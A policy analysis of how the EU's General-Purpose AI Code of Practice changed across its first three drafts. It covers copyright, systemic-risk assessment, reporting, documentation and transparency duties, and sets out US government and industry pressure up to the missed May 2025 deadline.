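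The third draft's measures still applied to models placed on the EU market, wherever the provider had trained them, and the original statement remained in the Act's preamble. Removing it from the Code made the Code less explicit but did not clearly change anyone's duties. Rightsholders still wanted the statement back, and cited an answer by Virkkunen to a parliamentary question that supported their reading.

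### What providers had to publish or show the AI Office

Of the three drafts, the first would have given the AI Office the most information. Providers would have told it, on request, about their data sources and their permissions to use protected works. The second draft's copyright section had no such measure, although providers still had to describe in their technical documentation how they acquired data.

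The second draft required the most public disclosure. Providers would publish a summary of their copyright policy, the names of their training crawlers and how they complied with opt-outs. The third draft only encouraged them to publish the summary. They had to let "affected rightsholders" obtain the details of crawlers and opt-outs, but publishing them was just one example of how to do this. The chairs also removed all performance indicators from the Code, which ended the separate record-keeping on datasets, lawful access and piracy sites.

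The first draft encouraged providers to accept complaints about the use of protected works, and the second made this compulsory for all but small companies. The third draft extended the requirement to small companies but limited complaints to breaches of the Code's copyright section, as Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* notes. A novelist who discovered that a provider had trained on her book could no longer use the procedure to complain about that alone, and would have to argue that the provider had broken a particular commitment, for example by ignoring robots.txt.

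A separate dispute concerned the public summary of training content, for which the AI Office was writing a template. The template's outline would have let providers list only the top 10% of the domains they had scraped. According to COMMUNIA, civil society and rightsholders wanted complete lists, while providers did not want to disclose any domains. Rightsholders cared about this because they can rarely enforce an opt-out if they don't know who has used their work.

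### The rightsholders' complaint

Companies were still dissatisfied with the third draft. A representative of CCIA told Euronews (2025) that the draft's "far-ranging obligations" on copyright and transparency would threaten trade secrets. Rightsholders, by contrast, objected that it required less than existing law. Piracy Monitor's *Rights-holders call EU's AI Code of Practice inadequate* reports that thirty-eight organisations backed a joint statement against the draft. The statement, which STM published as *Joint statement on the third draft of the EU AI Act's GPAI*, concludes that "No Code would be better" than this one.

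Their main argument was that the law requires compliance, not just reasonable efforts to comply. The mining exception applies only to works accessed lawfully, so a company that tries to get lawful access and fails cannot use the exception. On this view, a provider could follow the Code faithfully and still infringe copyright.

The third draft states that it does not affect copyright law, so rightsholders would have kept their right to sue. This did not satisfy German rightsholders, whose statement argued that companies would treat the Code as their guide to lawful behaviour, and that vague wording would in practice settle open legal questions against authors. They suggested that the Code name those questions, which would also have been a useful warning for providers.

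Some of the criticism went too far. The draft weakened the requirement to be transparent about compliance with opt-outs, but the joint statement says that it "removes entirely" this requirement. Rightsholders would also probably not have been better off with no Code, unless weak guidance does more harm than none. Without a Code, they would have lost the firm commitments on robots.txt and paywalls and gained no new right against providers.

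Their campaign got some attention from governments. STM's *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* reports that several, including Spain's, called for a comprehensive revision before adoption.

### Data that providers did not crawl

In *Is Web Scraping the Only Copyright Concern for AI?* (2025), published by the think tank Open Future, Paul Keller pointed out that the third draft limited its commitments on rights reservations to data from "crawling the World Wide Web". The AI Act makes no such distinction, and developers obtain data in many other ways. Keller gave the example of Meta, which used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to download large collections of books, many of them pirated. The measure on piracy sites would not apply, because BitTorrent is not web crawling.

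The important change was to the commitment on lawful access, since the piracy measure had already been about crawling in the earlier drafts. In the first two drafts, the lawful access commitment covered all text and data mining, however a provider had obtained the works, so it could have applied to BitTorrent downloads. The third draft replaced it with a ban on bypassing paywalls that applied only to crawling. For works obtained in other ways, the third draft kept only the question about robots.txt and the general promise to have a copyright policy.

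### A dataset of pirated books

Suppose a provider pays a data broker for the text of 10,000 books. The broker took 2,000 of them from a pirate website without telling the provider, and no rightsholder has given permission.

Under the first draft, a provider getting books from a data broker would have had to carry out due diligence before signing the contract. If it asked sensible questions and the broker lied, it would probably have met that duty. It might still have broken the separate commitment to "ensure" lawful access, if pirated copies do not count as lawfully accessible. The AI Office could also have asked it to show where the books came from and what permissions it had.

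Under the second draft, the provider would have been more likely to discover the problem. It would have sought assurances about the books' copyright status and considered whether they were plausible. If the assurances weren't good enough, the provider could have checked a random sample of the books. A sample of 50 would almost certainly have included several pirated ones. These would have looked like ordinary novels, but the provider could have asked the broker for the licences. A provider that made these efforts and was still deceived would have kept its commitments.

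Under the third draft, the provider would only need to ask whether the broker's crawler had followed robots.txt. The broker could truthfully answer yes, because the file would belong to the pirate website, whose operators would have no reason to block crawlers to protect authors. The provider would have fulfilled Measure I.2.4 but could still be liable for copyright infringement.

If the provider had crawled the same website itself, and a European court had already recognised it as a piracy site, the third draft would have required reasonable efforts to exclude it. The provider avoided that commitment by buying the books from a broker. Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code* reports that the chairs deleted Measure I.2.4, so the final Code does not contain even the question about robots.txt.

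## Systemic risks, reporting and documentation in the first three drafts

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the chairs cut the list of risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk would have to assess, from six to four. They also dropped the numerical targets they had proposed and reduced what providers would have to publish about their safety work. They expanded other duties, especially the requirements for rigorous model testing.

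### From six risks to four

Measure 6 of the European Commission's first draft listed six systemic risks as the starting point for a provider's assessment. For each risk, the provider would work out how its model could cause the harm, test the model and plan safeguards. The provider could choose to add other risks, such as major accidents or large-scale surveillance.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
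|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of "loss of human oversight" | Not a separate risk |
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory if large-scale and harmful | Mandatory |
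| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Only under certain conditions |

In the European Commission's second draft, the chairs separated five "selected" risks, which every provider had to assess, from "additional" ones. The additional risks included infrastructure failures, privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. It was unclear whether providers had to consider these, because one passage committed them to doing so and another only invited them to.

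The chairs also merged automated AI research, in which models help to build more capable models, into "loss of human oversight". The first draft had treated it as a risk in its own right because it could speed up AI development unpredictably. After this change, a company whose staff closely supervised such research could more easily argue that humans still had oversight, however fast the research was going. The chairs did keep automated research on a separate list of capabilities that providers had to consider when analysing risks.

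The second draft also narrowed the definition of manipulation. The first draft's definition covered disinformation, loss of trust in the media and even the "oversimplification of knowledge", which could describe much ordinary chatbot use. The second draft concentrated on election interference and sophisticated manipulation campaigns.

The AI Office added a note to the second draft suggesting that parts of the risk list might belong in its own guidelines instead. It reasoned that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for all providers, whether or not they sign the Code.

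Manipulation and loss of control were still mandatory in the third draft, despite industry's objections to both.

### The dispute over discrimination

In the second draft, the chairs defined the risk of discrimination as large-scale illegal discrimination that results from a model's own tendencies. One example was the widespread use of a model in high-stakes automated decisions. The definition excluded intentional misuse, so it would not have covered an employer who deliberately used a model to reject women.

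Google asked for the code to cover only risks that providers can mitigate in the model itself, which would probably have made assessing the risk of discrimination optional. The chairs' criteria in the second draft, by contrast, had allowed for risks that a provider can assess but not mitigate.

There is a good case for the chairs' original position. If a model ranks equally qualified job applicants differently because of their ethnic origin, its provider can discover this with one set of tests and warn every employer that uses the model. Without those tests, each employer would have to find the problem separately. The warning is useful even if only the employers can prevent the harm.

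The chairs removed discrimination from the mandatory list in the third draft. Later in March, the lawmakers who had worked on the Act complained in their letter to the Commission that testing for wide-scale discrimination and disinformation had become voluntary.

"Voluntary" is not quite accurate. Under Measure II.3.1 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider must assess a risk outside the four if it meets two conditions:

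- The provider can reasonably foresee that its model will pose the risk.
- The risk is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

To decide this, the provider considers, "as appropriate", the draft's list of other risks, evidence from similar models, current research, and the views of experts and affected groups.

"Reasonably" sets an objective standard, at least on paper, so a provider could not avoid the duty just because it had never considered discrimination. But the provider would make the first decision and choose much of the evidence for it. A company releasing a model that recruitment firms are likely to use could hardly claim that bias in hiring was unforeseeable. It could more plausibly argue that the second condition was not met, because much weaker models also discriminate.

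If the company decided on this ground not to run tests, the AI Office would first have to win an argument about the definition of systemic risk. Under the second draft, it could have just checked whether the company had done the assessment. The lawmakers were therefore right about the practical effect, even though the duty had not disappeared.

Their complaint about disinformation is weaker, because developers still had to assess the risk of large-scale manipulation. This would probably cover a campaign that used a model to deceive voters, though probably not a chatbot's mistakes, such as giving the wrong date for an election. But the chairs had already dropped misinformation from the definition in the second draft.

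Removing discrimination from the mandatory list also affected providers that still chose to assess it. Providers had to set risk tiers only for the four mandatory risks. These tiers are levels of risk defined in advance, including at least one that the provider considers unacceptable. The chairs explained that tiers might not suit other risks, which is reasonable, since it is easier to say when a model gives too much help with a biological weapon than how much bias should stop a release. Without a tier, however, the AI Office has no predefined limit to hold the provider to.

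The third draft added a requirement that providers write, for every risk they selected, at least one scenario showing how their model could lead to the harm, including through foreseeable misuse.

### Targets and engineering hours

Key performance indicators, or KPIs, were meant to turn general promises into something the AI Office could check. The first draft mentioned them without proposing any. The second draft had dozens, many with numerical targets for large companies:

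- At least 80% of the evaluations used for the highest risk tier would be state of the art.
- Other researchers or engineers would have reproduced half of the evaluations for that tier.
- Exploratory safety research would take up 10% of all research hours.
- The company would share three new evaluation tools with at least five other providers or evaluators.

The best-known target was for the engineering hours spent on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example with better prompts or extra training. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. For the most serious risks, engineers would spend 75% as many hours on elicitation as on the company's largest project outside safety, and for lesser risks 33%.

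The target's wording did not make clear whether the comparison was with all the hours spent on the other project or only those spent on elicitation, and the two could differ greatly. The measure it belonged to suggests the latter. On that reading, a company that had spent 1,000 hours on elicitation, or getting the best out of a model, for its main research project would spend about 750 hours doing the same when testing the model on biological weapons.

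The chairs removed the target because they considered it inappropriate for the size and structure of many providers, and added that it "would not be sufficient either". They did not mention Microsoft's point about automation.

The chairs dropped most of the other targets for testing because they were vulnerable to "specification gaming", meaning a company could meet them without achieving their purpose. The concern was justified, since a company that fell short of an 80% target could have reached it by leaving its weaker evaluations out of the report. The third draft had no KPIs, and the chairs told participants not to expect any in the final Code.

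With the KPIs removed, the AI Office would have lost a rare chance to compare a company's effort on safety with its effort on commercial work. The third draft still required "adequate" computing power and "appropriate" staffing for evaluations, but gave no figure to measure them against. However, the chairs had described the KPIs as preliminary from the start, so removing them is not comparable to dropping a settled duty.

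Under the second draft, companies would aim for the quality of scientific peer review in their tests. The third draft raised the standard, requiring results reported to the AI Office to be at least as rigorous as a paper accepted by a major machine learning conference or a leading journal. Small companies could agree on an alternative with the AI Office.

### Checks after release

Under the first draft, a provider would update its safety report on each released model at least every six months, mainly by running the relevant tests again. It would also review its Safety and Security Framework every year. The second draft kept the six-monthly reassessment of models and increased the framework review to every six months. One KPI was to repeat all the evaluations relevant to the highest risk tier, and another was to repeat half of the rest.

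In the third draft, the chairs moved towards Microsoft's request, replacing the fixed re-evaluation cycle with "more flexible trigger criteria" to avoid unnecessary work. For example, a provider would reassess a model, as necessary, after a material change in how companies used it in their products.

Reassessing a model on a fixed schedule wastes effort when nothing has changed, but reassessing it only when something changes depends on somebody noticing the change. Users may gradually find better ways around a model's safeguards, without any single event to prompt a new assessment. A test every six months would have a fair chance of revealing this. Without one, the AI Office could rely on results that were accurate at release but had since become misleading.

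The second draft also called for a check, six months after a model's release, on whether the company had followed its own framework. The corresponding commitment in the third draft mentions only whether the framework is adequate, and a company can have an adequate framework without following it.

The third draft made checks during development more demanding. The second had providers assess risks at set points in training, such as every two- to four-fold increase in computing power. The third added other possible milestones, for instance before the provider gives a model internet access or lets more people use it. At each milestone, the provider had to consider whether the model might reach a dangerous level before the next one and, if so, have safeguards ready.

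### Incidents and near-misses

The first draft had providers report both serious incidents and near-misses to the AI Office, although its main commitment mentioned only serious incidents. The chairs resolved this discrepancy in the second draft by only encouraging providers to report near-misses. The commitment on incidents in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also covers only serious ones, but in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft still asked for near-miss reports to be removed.

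The legal case for a narrower duty was strong, because Article 55 requires reports only on serious incidents, but the practical case was weaker. Near-misses may be the only warning a regulator gets of very rare disasters. If a model helped someone plan an attack on a water supply and the police stopped the attack before anyone was harmed, the event might not count as a serious incident. The AI Office would still want to know how the user got past the safeguards, especially if other companies' models had the same weakness.

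The Act's definition of a serious incident includes infringements of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. In the second draft, the chairs told providers to focus on incidents that are easier to identify: deaths and injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, and damage to property or the environment. Incident reporting therefore put less emphasis on discrimination nearly three months before discrimination was removed from the mandatory list of risks.

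The first draft also had providers warn the AI Office if they had strong reason to believe that a substantial systemic risk might materialise. The second draft mentioned such warnings in its general commitment on notifications but had no measure to implement them. The third draft's commitment on notifications didn't mention them.

The first draft did not specify what incident reports should contain. The second listed what to include, such as the causes, the evidence of the model's involvement and the company's response. The chairs also clarified that a report was not an admission of wrongdoing. The third draft extended the reporting duty to the model's entire lifecycle.

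### Whistleblowers

Employees are often the first to know that a company has ignored a risk. Under the first draft, companies would set up channels for whistleblowers, protect those who used them, and tell staff about any AI Office mailbox for complaints.

Some participants wanted the Code to restate the main duties in the EU's 2019 whistleblowing directive, which already applies to breaches of the AI Act. The chairs did this in the second draft. Companies with more than 50 employees would have to provide confidential internal reporting channels, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. The draft's key performance indicators also included anonymous reporting and yearly awareness campaigns.

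The third draft replaced all this with a promise not to retaliate against any worker who gives the AI Office or national authorities information about systemic risks. Companies would also remind workers about the mailbox every year, if it existed.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint of weaker protection is fair about internal channels, because this commitment would no longer have protected an engineer who raised a concern with her own manager. But the directive still applied in the EU, so repeating its rules in the Code had added little for workers there.

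The directive protects people who report breaches of the law. The new promise was broader in one respect, because it also covered workers who reported serious risks that broke no rule. It applied to "any worker", which could have helped staff in California, where most of the large developers are based and where the directive offers little protection.

### Safety frameworks and model reports

Under the first draft, providers would publish their frameworks and their reports on individual models. They could redact any information whose publication would substantially increase systemic risk, and commercial secrets whose disclosure would do more harm than good.

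Providers objected that publishing the model reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The concession in the second draft was to let a company publish a similar document instead, such as the model card or system card that developers usually release with a new model. The chairs wrote that they had responded by allowing companies to redact sensitive commercial information, but the first draft had already allowed this in almost the same words. The KPIs set deadlines of 15 working days for an updated framework and five days for a report or summary.

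The third draft added a more important condition, that providers would publish information about systemic risks only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation". This answered the legal objection fairly well, because it tied publication to a duty in Article 55. But the company would be the first to judge what was necessary, and the deadlines were gone, along with the KPIs. Outside researchers could no longer count on being able to compare two companies' frameworks or check whether a company had quietly relaxed its own limits.

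The AI Office would still have received a report on each model, but the chairs had already weakened the Office's position in the second draft. Originally, companies would have had to send the report before deciding to release a model, and their managers would have used the same document to make the decision. Some participants warned that requiring the same document could backfire, because legal departments might insist on approving any internal research into risks. The chairs dropped that requirement and instead asked companies to include their reasons for the release. They also moved the deadline to the day of release.

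The warning about legal departments was plausible, but the AI Office was no longer assured of seeing the same evidence as the company's managers. A report written for a regulator may leave out doubts expressed inside the company.

### Model size, energy and training data

The documentation duties applied to every provider except those with exempt open-source models. The first draft described most items in a sentence or two. The second draft had a much longer list, which the chairs turned into a form in the transparency section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

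| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Total and active parameters; number and types of layers | Total and active parameters | Total parameters, plus a size range |
| Energy used in training | Consumption, hardware provider, location, energy sources and emissions, as examples | Consumption, hardware owner, location, energy mix and emissions | Consumption |
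| Amount of training data | Number of data points | Number of data points | Number to at least two significant figures |
| Sources of training data | Share from each source | Share from each source | Types of source, without shares |
| Web crawlers | Not in the documentation | Names, operators and dates | Not in the form |
| People who label data | Information on data annotation | Names of organisations; number and location of workers | Methods and resources used |
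| Computing used to run the model | Included | Amount for a fixed task | Amount for a fixed task |

The third draft's form has eight of the size bands that Google wanted, but it also has a field for the total number of parameters, to at least two significant figures. The form no longer includes the number of active parameters, which is a better guide to running costs for models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each word they produce.

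The chairs cut more of the detail on energy, as Google had wanted. The Act's annex on documentation requires only a model's known or estimated energy consumption, so the companies had a reasonable argument that reporting emissions went beyond it. But the information is useful. If training takes 10,000 megawatt-hours, it emits about 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide on a clean grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 5,000 tonnes on a grid that emits ten times as much. Without the location or energy mix, the AI Office could not tell which figure was closer.

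A provider that lacked the figures to estimate its consumption, for example because it rented its computers, could instead state what information was missing.

The biggest loss on training data was the share that came from each source. A company that took 99% of its data from the web and 1% from its own users would tick the same two boxes as a company that did the reverse, although the second would raise much more serious privacy questions. The AI Office would also no longer learn from the form how many people labelled the data or in which countries they worked.

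Microsoft had feared that describing the training process would endanger its trade secrets. The second draft called for the objective and method of every training stage, while the form calls for a general description of the main stages, in about 200 words. Providers could also describe either a model's intended uses or its prohibited ones, whereas the second draft had required both.

The form still asks for other details the companies objected to, including figures for the amount of training data and the computing needed to run a model. It also asks for the length of training and the total time used on each type of chip. The chairs' example lists 90 days of training and a total of 400,000 days of use for one type of Nvidia chip. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an average of about 4,400 chips, so the AI Office could still estimate the number of chips even though the form no longer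 asks for it.

All providers still had to describe how they dealt with personal data, illegal or harmful content, and biases in their training data. The entry on bias would give the AI Office some information about discrimination from every provider that had to complete the form, but it covered only what the company did to the data, not how the finished model treated people.

The chairs also restricted access to the documentation. In the first two drafts, both the AI Office and national authorities could request it. In the third, national authorities had to go through the AI Office, which would state its legal basis and purpose and request only what was "strictly necessary". But the third draft also required companies to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after withdrawing a model, a period neither earlier draft had specified.

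The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, complained that the third draft dramatically limited transparency and required providers to disclose only "contact details". The documentation measures would indeed have required providers to make only those details public. But all three drafts only encouraged companies to consider publishing their documentation, so none would have given a journalist the right to know how much electricity a company had used to train its model.

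## Pressure from the US government, February to May 2025

The US government had no vote on the Code, but the companies pressing hardest for changes to it were American. In January 2025, President Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the EU's technology regulations were "a form of taxation", according to the Bloomberg report *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* by Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli. Over the next three months, the administration moved from general complaints to a letter about the Code's third draft.

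### Vance's speech in Paris

On 11 February, a week after Meta's Joel Kaplan called the Code unworkable, Vice-President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The audience included European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Vance also said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

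GZERO Media reported Vance's Paris speech alongside Meta's and Google's attacks on the Code. But the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) shows that Vance did not mention the Code or the AI Act. He named only two EU laws. He criticised the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, for policing misinformation, and blamed the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, for endless compliance costs at smaller firms. The speech is good evidence that the administration disliked EU digital rules in general, but it doesn't show that anyone in the White House had a view on the Code's second draft, the current version at the time.

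Vance also departed from what large AI companies wanted to hear, warning governments to ask who benefits when a "massive incumbent" requests safety regulation. He was not criticizing Meta and Google's campaign in Brussels, since they were asking for less regulation, but he was not praising them either. Emmanuel Macron, who co-hosted the Paris summit, was also urging the EU to deregulate, according to CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*.

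### The memorandum threatening tariffs

Ten days later, on 21 February, Trump signed a presidential memorandum that threatened tariffs over foreign taxes and regulations (Federal Register, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion*, 2025). A president can use a memorandum, like an executive order, to give instructions to federal agencies.

The memorandum sets out a policy for cases where a foreign government uses taxes or regulation to burden American companies. If the burden is "discriminatory, disproportionate", or designed to transfer significant funds or intellectual property abroad, the administration "will act, imposing tariffs" and taking other measures. Trump did not impose any tariff in the document itself. Instead, he gave officials several tasks that could lead to one:

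- **Digital services taxes:** The US Trade Representative, who handles trade negotiations and disputes, would decide whether to renew investigations into these taxes in France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom.
- **Other regulations:** The Trade Representative and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries would identify foreign practices that undermined American companies' competitiveness, and recommend responses.
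- **Free speech:** The same officials would investigate whether EU countries or the United Kingdom were pushing American companies to develop or use their products in ways that undermined free speech.
- **Complaints from companies:** The Trade Representative would set up a process for American businesses to report foreign rules that harmed them disproportionately.

Trump's memorandum does not name the AI Act or any other EU digital law. The White House's fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Issues Directive to Prevent the Unfair Exploitation* (2025), mentions the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which sets competition rules for the largest platforms, but not the AI Act. The fact sheet is milder than the memorandum about the consequences, saying only that the administration "will consider" responses such as tariffs.

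The policy was still broad enough to cover the Act. An American company could easily call a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover a disproportionate penalty. Trump also told officials to consider any foreign practice that might force a company to "jeopardize its intellectual property". Earlier that month, Google and Microsoft had made much the same complaint to German ministries about the Code's second draft. The investigation into free speech covered how companies develop their products, so it could conceivably have reached the Code's measures on manipulation.

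The policy would have been harder to apply to the Code itself, because a company could decline to sign and the Commission could not yet fine anyone under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The memorandum made the Commission's general position more difficult, because any strict digital rule might now lead to US tariffs. But it did not specify which measures in the Code, if any, the US government would regard as grounds for a tariff.

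### The US Mission's letter

The administration became more specific in April, when the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter about the third draft. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) first reported the letter on 25 April in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, for the regulatory news service MLex. They reported that the Mission had also written to several European governments and opposed adopting the Code in its current form. Bloomberg covered the letter a day later.

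Writing to national governments made sense because the member states had to assess the finished Code through the AI Board. Most participants in the drafting lacked this route, although European rightsholders had won some governments' support for their own objections.

The Mission did not make the letter public, and no full text appears to have been released since, but two reporters saw what the Americans had written. On 29 April, *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described a "detailed commentary" that accompanied a démarche, a formal diplomatic request to another government. In early May, Politico's *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025) drew on the letter, which Politico had obtained. It is unclear whether the commentary was part of the letter or a separate document. The table separates what these two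 reporters read from what people told Bloomberg.

| What the Mission did or wrote | Reported by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a letter to the Commission | Volpicelli and colleagues | Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, on the record |
| Sent it to several European governments | Volpicelli and colleagues | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| Called the Code excessively burdensome and raised concerns about the AI Act at large | Volpicelli and colleagues | One unnamed person |
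| Offered its technology experts to answer EU officials' questions | Volpicelli and colleagues | The same unnamed person |
| Asked the EU to pause the AI Act, or at least to fix the Code | Bertuzzi | Read in the commentary |
| Wanted more flexibility, less prescription, closer alignment with the Act, stronger protection of trade secrets and clarity on copyright law | Bertuzzi | Read in the commentary |
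| Wrote that the draft had "flaws" and that several elements were "not found in the AI Act" | Haeck | Read in the letter |
| Wanted improvements "to better enable AI innovation" | Haeck | Read in the letter |

The reports differ on how much the Americans were demanding. Bloomberg's article opened by saying that the administration was pressing Europe to "ditch" the rulebook, but it described the letter itself only as opposing the Code's adoption in its current form. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*, which relied on Bloomberg, went further, saying that the Mission had insisted on the Code's withdrawal. This is probably an exaggeration, since the two reporters who had seen the American text both described requests for improvements. A government that wanted the Code withdrawn would have had little reason to explain how to amend it.

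Asking to pause the AI Act was more radical than asking to withdraw the Code would have been, because a pause would have suspended companies' duties under Articles 53 and 55. Without a Code, companies would still have had to comply with those articles from 2 August, but with less guidance on how to do so. The chairs had no power to grant a pause, because the dates were set in the Act, so only the fallback request was relevant to them.

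MLex's *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful* reported that a leading AI scientist thought the drafters should treat the letter as helpful suggestions. The offer of experts fits this view. A letter can contain useful technical criticism and still put political pressure on its recipient, especially if the sender has recently threatened tariffs, though neither Bloomberg nor Politico reported that this letter mentioned them.

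The news came out just after the Commission had fined Apple and Meta a combined €700 million under its competition rules. A spokesman for the US National Security Council called the fines "economic extortion", echoing the title of Trump's memorandum. Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, had meanwhile been writing to EU leaders about free speech. Haeck noted that the administration had attacked the EU's AI rules less publicly than its rules on social media and competition.

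### How the letter compared with the companies' requests

Google and Microsoft had already asked for most of the changes proposed in the American commentary. Google had complained in February about overly prescriptive rules, and Microsoft had asked the chairs to define outcomes instead of methods. Both had warned that the second draft could expose confidential information. The Mission's complaint about elements "not found in the AI Act" was also the companies' main legal argument, which is stronger against some measures than others. Haeck does not identify these elements, but external evaluation is an obvious candidate because the companies had often objected to it on the same ground.

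The Mission's request for a clearer relationship between the Code and copyright law is harder to interpret, because it could have helped either providers or rightsholders. European rightsholders had also complained that the third draft left legal questions open, and the United States has large publishers, film studios and record companies as well as AI developers. But the Mission's other requests would all have made the Code easier for providers, so this one was probably not meant to make it harder.

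The Mission went further on the AI Act itself than the companies had in their detailed papers, which were about how to change the Code. Even Google's paper, which was harsher, did not make a pause in the Act its main request. Around the time the letter became public, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was still fairly positive about the Code, saying that it "can be helpful" but might not be if it tried to do too many competing things. A company that planned to sign would have preferred an easier Code to no Code, whereas the administration objected to the EU regulating American technology companies in the first place.

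Haeck also points out that the Mission took advantage of the Commission's own new emphasis on AI innovation. European lobbyists had done something similar when the national digital associations told the Commission, in *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*, that the draft's reporting obligations conflicted with its agenda of simplifying regulation. By late April, an American official could have found nearly every argument in the letter in newspapers or published position papers, so the overlap is weak evidence that the companies helped to write the letter.

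### Kaplan's remark about Washington

Kaplan's remarks at the Brussels event in early February are better evidence of contact. He said that Meta would not sign the Code as it stood, then added that the US administration was prepared to defend American technology companies and that Meta would "make sure that they understand what we experience".

Kaplan's remark shows that Meta intended to tell the administration about its difficulties with EU regulation, and was happy for European officials to know it. He made the remark before Vance's speech, Trump's memorandum and the Mission's letter. Meta probably went on to raise the subject in Washington.

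The remark doesn't show that Meta complained about the Code in particular, since Kaplan also objected to EU fines. Nor does it show that Meta asked for a letter or supplied any of it. Records of meetings between Meta and the administration, or a company draft with the same wording as the letter, would be much stronger evidence, but the reports by Bloomberg and Politico mention neither. The complaints process that Trump ordered in February gave companies an official way to seek help against foreign rules, but that doesn't prove that anyone used it against the Code.

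The influence may also have run partly in the other direction. Trump had described EU regulation as a tax in January, before Kaplan compared EU fines to tariffs, so Kaplan may have been using language that would appeal to the president. And the Mission didn't need a company to prompt it to write the letter, because monitoring foreign laws that affect American businesses is part of an embassy's normal work.

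Companies often ask their governments for help with foreign regulation, so coordination would not have been improper in itself. But if the companies supplied the letter's arguments, it repeated their objection with the government's backing, whereas the chairs had somewhat more reason to think the criticism was technically sound if American officials reached their conclusions independently. The public evidence doesn't settle which is closer to the truth.

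### The Commission's answers

In public, the Commission said little about the letter. Regnier confirmed that it had arrived, and Agence Europe reported in its headline that the Commission would "not back down". Regnier also told Politico that signatories would get "increased trust" from the AI Office and a reduced administrative burden. These assurances answered the complaint about burdens without conceding that the draft was too demanding. By then, the Commission was also warning that life could be more complicated for companies that did not sign.

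Henna Virkkunen had made a more useful promise for the Code's critics in February, when she said at the Paris summit that the Code would not create "any extra burden". She said this about two months before the letter, so she cannot have been replying to it. The promise was also ambiguous, because "extra" could have meant beyond the AI Act, in which case she was only restating the Commission's legal position that the Code creates no new obligations. If she meant that companies would have no additional work, the promise would have been almost impossible to keep with a usefully detailed code.

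In early May, an AI Office official described American companies as "very proactive" and saw no sign that they were pulling back because of the change of administration, according to Kroet's *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*. The official could not say whether the companies were likely to sign the Code, but stressed that it was important that they did.

The official was well placed to see whether companies still attended meetings and sent comments, but also had an interest in presenting the process as healthy. Companies could also stay engaged while lobbying hard, negotiating over individual measures in Brussels and hoping that their government would persuade the Commission to accept a weaker text. The official's statement is therefore evidence against an American boycott of the drafting, but little evidence of whether political pressure made the Commission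 more willing to compromise.

The Commission was also under pressure not to cater to AI developers. The lawmaker Brando Benifei told Politico that the Code must not be "designed primarily to make AI model providers happy". He also wanted its obligations to apply somehow to companies that refused to sign, which would have weakened their threats to refuse.

### Why the Code missed its deadline

The Act's deadline for the Code, 2 May, passed without a final text. People involved in the process and reporters who followed it gave several explanations:

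- **More time for consultation:** The AI Office official told Kroet that the Commission had received a number of requests to keep consultations open longer than planned.
- **Disputes about scope:** Boniface de Champris of CCIA, the technology trade group, told Haeck that "months" had gone on debates beyond the Act's agreed scope, including a proposal that lawmakers had explicitly rejected.
- **The Commission's guidelines:** The Commission was writing separate guidelines on the rules for general-purpose models and wanted the Code to match them, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers get confirmation of delays to EU code of practice*.
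- **Winning over the companies:** The same report said the Commission also wanted to secure the support of major AI companies, amid pressure from the US government.

Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* also reported that the delay came amid widespread criticism and intense lobbying by large technology companies.

These explanations are mostly compatible. The schedule had slipped before the letter, because the third draft came out about three weeks late. Comments on it closed on 30 March, which left the chairs 33 days to finish, compared with the 55 days they had taken to turn comments on the second draft into the third. Finishing on time would therefore have been difficult even without pressure from Washington.

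The official's explanation fits this timetable well but does not identify who made the requests. Some may have come from industry associations, since eight had complained in January about short deadlines. The European Writers' Council, on the opposite side of the copyright dispute, had made the same complaint that month.

CCIA's explanation is partly plausible, because arguments about scope did take up time. But it leaves out the companies' part in the dispute. They spent months contesting measures such as external evaluation, some of which had a reasonable basis in the Act. De Champris also didn't name the rejected proposal, so the claim is difficult to check.

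The guidelines were a more practical problem, because a company needs to know whether it counts as a provider, for instance after modifying somebody else's model, before it can decide what the Code would require of it. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported on 30 April that the Commission had already said in its consultation on the guidelines that it expected to publish both the guidelines and the Code in May or June. In an email to participants, the AI Office promised the final Code only "ahead of August 2025".

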